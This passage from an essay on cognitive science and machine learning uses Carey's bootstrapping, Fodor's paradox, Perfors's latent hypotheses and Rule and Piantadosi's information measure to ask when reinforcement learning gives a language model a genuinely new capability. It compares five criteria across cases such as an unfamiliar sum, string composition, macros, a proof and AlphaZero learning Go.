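Carey's main counterexample is how children learn numbers. A child of two or three can often recite "one, two, three, four, five, six" without knowing what most of the words mean. At one stage, a child will hand over two toys when asked for two, but a handful when asked for five. Children learn the first three or four number words one at a time, over about a year. Then, at around three and a half, they suddenly understand the rest of their counting list.

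In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey attributes this leap to a process she calls bootstrapping. The words in the memorized list are at first nearly meaningless placeholders. The child notices that the next word in the list goes with one more object, and extends this pattern to the words it doesn't yet understand. Carey (2004) gives a parallel from the history of mathematics, in which "number" once covered only positive whole numbers and later included zero, fractions and negative numbers.

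Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, argues that such processes create new primitives, meaning concepts that can't be defined using the ones the child already had. If so, learning increases what a mind can express, and Fodor was wrong. Shea (2011), in *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content*, suggests that Carey avoids Fodor's paradox by rejecting a hidden assumption that explaining how someone acquires a concept must appeal to the content of the concepts they already have.

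Lance Rips and colleagues object that bootstrapping is circular, which supports something like Fodor's position. To infer that the next word always means one more object, a child must already be able to represent "one more than n" for any n. Otherwise, the child might just as well conclude that the words start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two, since this rule also fits everything the child has learned about small numbers.

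The philosopher Georges Rey argues that the child could express number concepts all along and has only begun to use them. Carey replied that having a concept in this sense is "unproblematic, but empty". Even someone who thinks that babies are born with almost no concepts would agree that they have the potential to develop the ones they later use. The same reply works against the first premise of the collapse argument. If a base model "can" emit every proof only in the sense that some process could lead it to do so, the claim is unproblematic, but we can't infer from it whether the model has learned mathematics.

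### Counting with fixed primitives

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, answer the circularity objection without assuming that children create new primitives. Their computer model learns number words by searching for short, simple programs that fit the examples it has seen. Its primitives include tests for whether a set has one, two or three members, operations for selecting and removing a member, a way to get the next word on the counting list, and a way for a program to call itself.

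It eventually finds a program that works like this:

- If the set has one member, answer "one".
- Otherwise, remove a member, count what is left, and answer with the next word on the list.

Given three ducks, the program removes one and has to count the remaining two. It removes another, which leaves one duck, and the count for that is "one". It then moves along its list of number words once for each duck it removed, to "two" and then "three". None of the primitives is the concept of a whole number, but the program can count a set of any size it has a word for.

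Like a child, the model learns three or four number words separately before it suddenly learns the rest. It can also learn the system that starts again after ten, if the examples support it, so it doesn't need a built-in preference for the ordinary numbers. This is a good answer to Rips and colleagues, although it shows only that children *could* learn this way. Piantadosi and colleagues chose the primitives themselves and had to make assumptions where the evidence about children is incomplete.

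Their model partly supports Fodor, because its primitives could express the counting program before it saw any examples. By the closure argument, it has learned nothing. Yet it can give the right word for five ducks only after learning. It has gained only a particular arrangement of operations it already had, and people dispute whether the same kind of gain counts as a new capability when a language model learns to compose.

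### Possible and actual

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, explains how a learner can gain something even if it could have represented it from the start. She separates *latent* hypotheses, which are all the hypotheses a learner could represent, from *explicit* ones, which it is actually considering. Her analogy is a typewriter with unlimited paper. It could produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian, because the keyboard has no Cyrillic letters. However, nobody can read, edit or burn a copy of *The Tempest* until someone has typed it.

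Perfors calls Fodor's point "true but trivial". Every concept a person has must be one the human brain can represent, but a person can't reason with a concept that is only latent. Learning includes finding the right hypothesis as well as checking it.

She also argues that nobody could learn something outside the latent space. If a process added a new hypothesis to the space by following rules, those rules would define a larger space that already contained the hypothesis. If the process followed no rules, the hypothesis would have appeared at random, which isn't what people mean by learning. The second premise of the collapse argument therefore sets a standard no learner could meet, so it can't be a useful test of whether RL in particular teaches anything.

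Defenders of Fodor can agree with Perfors about the latent space. The blog post *fodor on concepts* (2013) says that if learning is induction, the space of hypotheses must be innate, and that nobody has ever denied this. Perfors doesn't deny it either, but she denies that being able to represent a concept means already having it.

Deigan's *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) disputes the same step for a different reason. Fodor assumes that anyone who does something must have had the ability to do it, but a beginner can hit a bullseye by luck. On many theories of learning, the mind generates hypotheses at random, so a learner can stumble on the right one without having been able to form it reliably, and can then keep it for later use.

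This describes RL on language models rather well. Qu's Gemma model succeeded a few times before RL, and those successes made learning possible, but they are poor evidence that it already had the ability. A base model that solves a problem once in a billion attempts is an even clearer case of luck. But Deigan's reply leaves many cases in between unsettled, since a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts may be partly able and partly lucky.

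Rule and Piantadosi deal with the middle ground by making possession a matter of degree. A learner's possession of a concept is

T − R,

where T is the total information needed to specify the concept and R is the information that the learner must still get from elsewhere. The unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. By their estimate, the text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor needs nearly all of them from the person typing. A word processor with an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters needs only about 57 bits, enough to press the buttons in the right order. Both can produce the same texts, but the second has nearly all of *The Hobbit* inside it.

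The same calculation works for the five-function string puzzle. A model that guesses blindly solves it once in 17 million attempts, so it lacks about 24 bits. If training raised its success rate to 3 percent, it would lack about 5 bits, and training would have supplied the other 19. Because this measure has no cut-off between what a model can and can't do, it doesn't determine whether 19 bits are enough for a new capability.

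Rule and Piantadosi also show how combining old parts can extend what a limited learner can express. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once can't express an idea that needs six. If it first names two groups of three symbols, it can express the same idea with those two names. Every actual learner has such limits, though Fodor set them aside as theoretically uninteresting. Macros similarly helped the small transformer work within its token limit.

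### If every unseen combination is new

Someone might avoid the collapse argument by counting every combination a learner hasn't met before as a new capability. Then a child who can add would gain a new capability by working out 7,384 + 2,659 for the first time. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so the child could gain 81 million capabilities without learning anything more about addition.

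Counting each unfamiliar sum as a new capability would make the term useless for describing or predicting what a learner can do. A tester who knows that a child can add reliably expects the child to get an unfamiliar sum right, and learns almost nothing when the child does. The closure argument is correct about this case.

An unfamiliar sum can help reveal how a model adds. A model that has memorized answers to common sums will fail on it, while one that has learned to carry will succeed. But the successful model gained its ability when it learned to carry, and the new sum only provides evidence of that ability.

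Any useful criterion has to distinguish learning to add from doing one more sum. The two extreme views fail to do this because they judge an answer without looking at the learner. On one view, nothing made from old parts is new, and on the other, a new arrangement of those parts is always enough.

### Five criteria and five cases

There are at least five ways to draw the line. A combination might count as a new capability if:

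- it was outside the model's effective support before training;
- it is irreducible, so no shorter chain of primitives gives the same result;
- what the learner gained is reusable on other tasks;
- the learner has stored the combination as a unit;
- it required a new internal mechanism.

The table applies these criteria to five cases. The sum is 7,384 + 2,659, done by someone who already adds reliably. The string composites are the ones Yuan and colleagues' model solved after RL on pairs. The macro is the small transformer's jump from "qiq" to *a*. The proof is Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture. The last case is AlphaZero learning Go from the rules. The sum and the proof involved no further training, so for them "before" means just before the attempt.

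| Case | Outside effective support before | Irreducible | Reusable | Stored as a unit | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar sum | No | Yes, if the primitives are single-digit sums | No | No | No |
| String composites | Some deep ones | Some | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Macro | The hardest problems it helped solve | Yes, until it counts as a primitive | Yes, within limits | Yes | Unknown |
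| Proof from known lemmas | No | Probably | Possibly | No | No |
| Go from the rules | Yes | Unclear | Across positions, but not across games | Partly | Yes |

No two columns agree on every case. *Irreducibility*, which describes a task rather than a learner's capability, gives the strangest results. The unfamiliar sum passes because every digit affects the answer, so the person can't skip any digits, but the person has learned nothing. In Go, each turn calls for one legal move, so it isn't clear which chain should be irreducible.

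Whether a task is irreducible also depends on the list of primitives. Going from "qiq" to *a* takes two contractions, so the task is irreducible at first. If the model learns to do it in one step and a tester adds that step to the list, the same task has a one-step solution. Irreducibility is still essential for designing experiments on composition.

Only the macro clearly meets the *stored as a unit* criterion. Units matter in Anderson's theory because they save time and memory. But Yuan and colleagues' model writes out its intermediate results, so by this criterion it would have no new capability no matter how many problems it learned to solve. Someone who memorized that 7,384 + 2,659 = 10,043 would gain a new capability, even though they could already work out the answer.

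The *new mechanism* criterion fits Go well. AlphaZero's network started with random weights, so training must have built whatever the network uses to judge a position. But the same is true of any network that starts from random weights, including one that only memorizes a telephone directory. A model that builds a new circuit for a task it could already do would also meet the criterion.

*Reuse* separates a method from an answer, as the example of the sum requires. It is also fairly easy to test. Yuan and colleagues held out half of their functions, and Abdulsalam and colleagues tested macros that training hadn't required. The proof is a borderline case. Its argument may be useful elsewhere, as the unit distance construction was within a week, but mathematicians can reuse an idea even if the model that found it learned nothing from doing so.

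However, a real ability can be narrow. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the one that learned to play Go can't play chess, but it still learned Go. Conversely, a simple habit such as continuing after the first intermediate result may help with many tasks, but it seems too slight to call a capability. Reuse shows how widely something applies rather than how much the learner has gained.

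*Effective support* is closest to what people usually mean when they say a learner can now do something. By this criterion, the sum and the proof are not new, but Go is. If ten of about 300 legal moves are good at each turn, a player who moves at random would choose well 100 times in a row about once in 10^148 games. The criterion can also be applied to each string problem separately, which makes sense when the model could already solve some of them.

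Whether a capability is new, though, depends on what counts as success. At the start of training, AlphaZero won about half of its decisive games because it was playing against itself, so winning a game was inside its effective support, but beating a strong player was far outside it. Qu adds that support depends on how a tester samples the model and which problems the tester chooses.

Memorizing a solution can also bring it into a model's effective support. Training on the answer to one difficult problem would be enough, even if it didn't help the model solve any other. Requiring reuse as well would exclude this case. Together, the two criteria would count a change as a new capability if it made a range of problems solvable in practice, including some the model hadn't trained on. The deeper string composites pass this test, as do the problems that the small transformer could solve only after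 it learned macros.

Even the combined test can count a hidden ability as new. If a developer trained a model to answer every request with an apology, the model's effective support would shrink to almost nothing. Reversing that training would seem to create thousands of reusable capabilities. The objection that Llama could already compose before Yuan and colleagues trained it on single functions describes a milder version of this problem.

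A tester can look for hidden abilities by trying different prompts or by fine-tuning the model on a few examples. But the examples might teach the ability instead of revealing it. Qu's two Qwen models began to solve mixed chains after a hundred worked examples, but those results don't show whether the models learned to combine the operations from the examples or could already do so.
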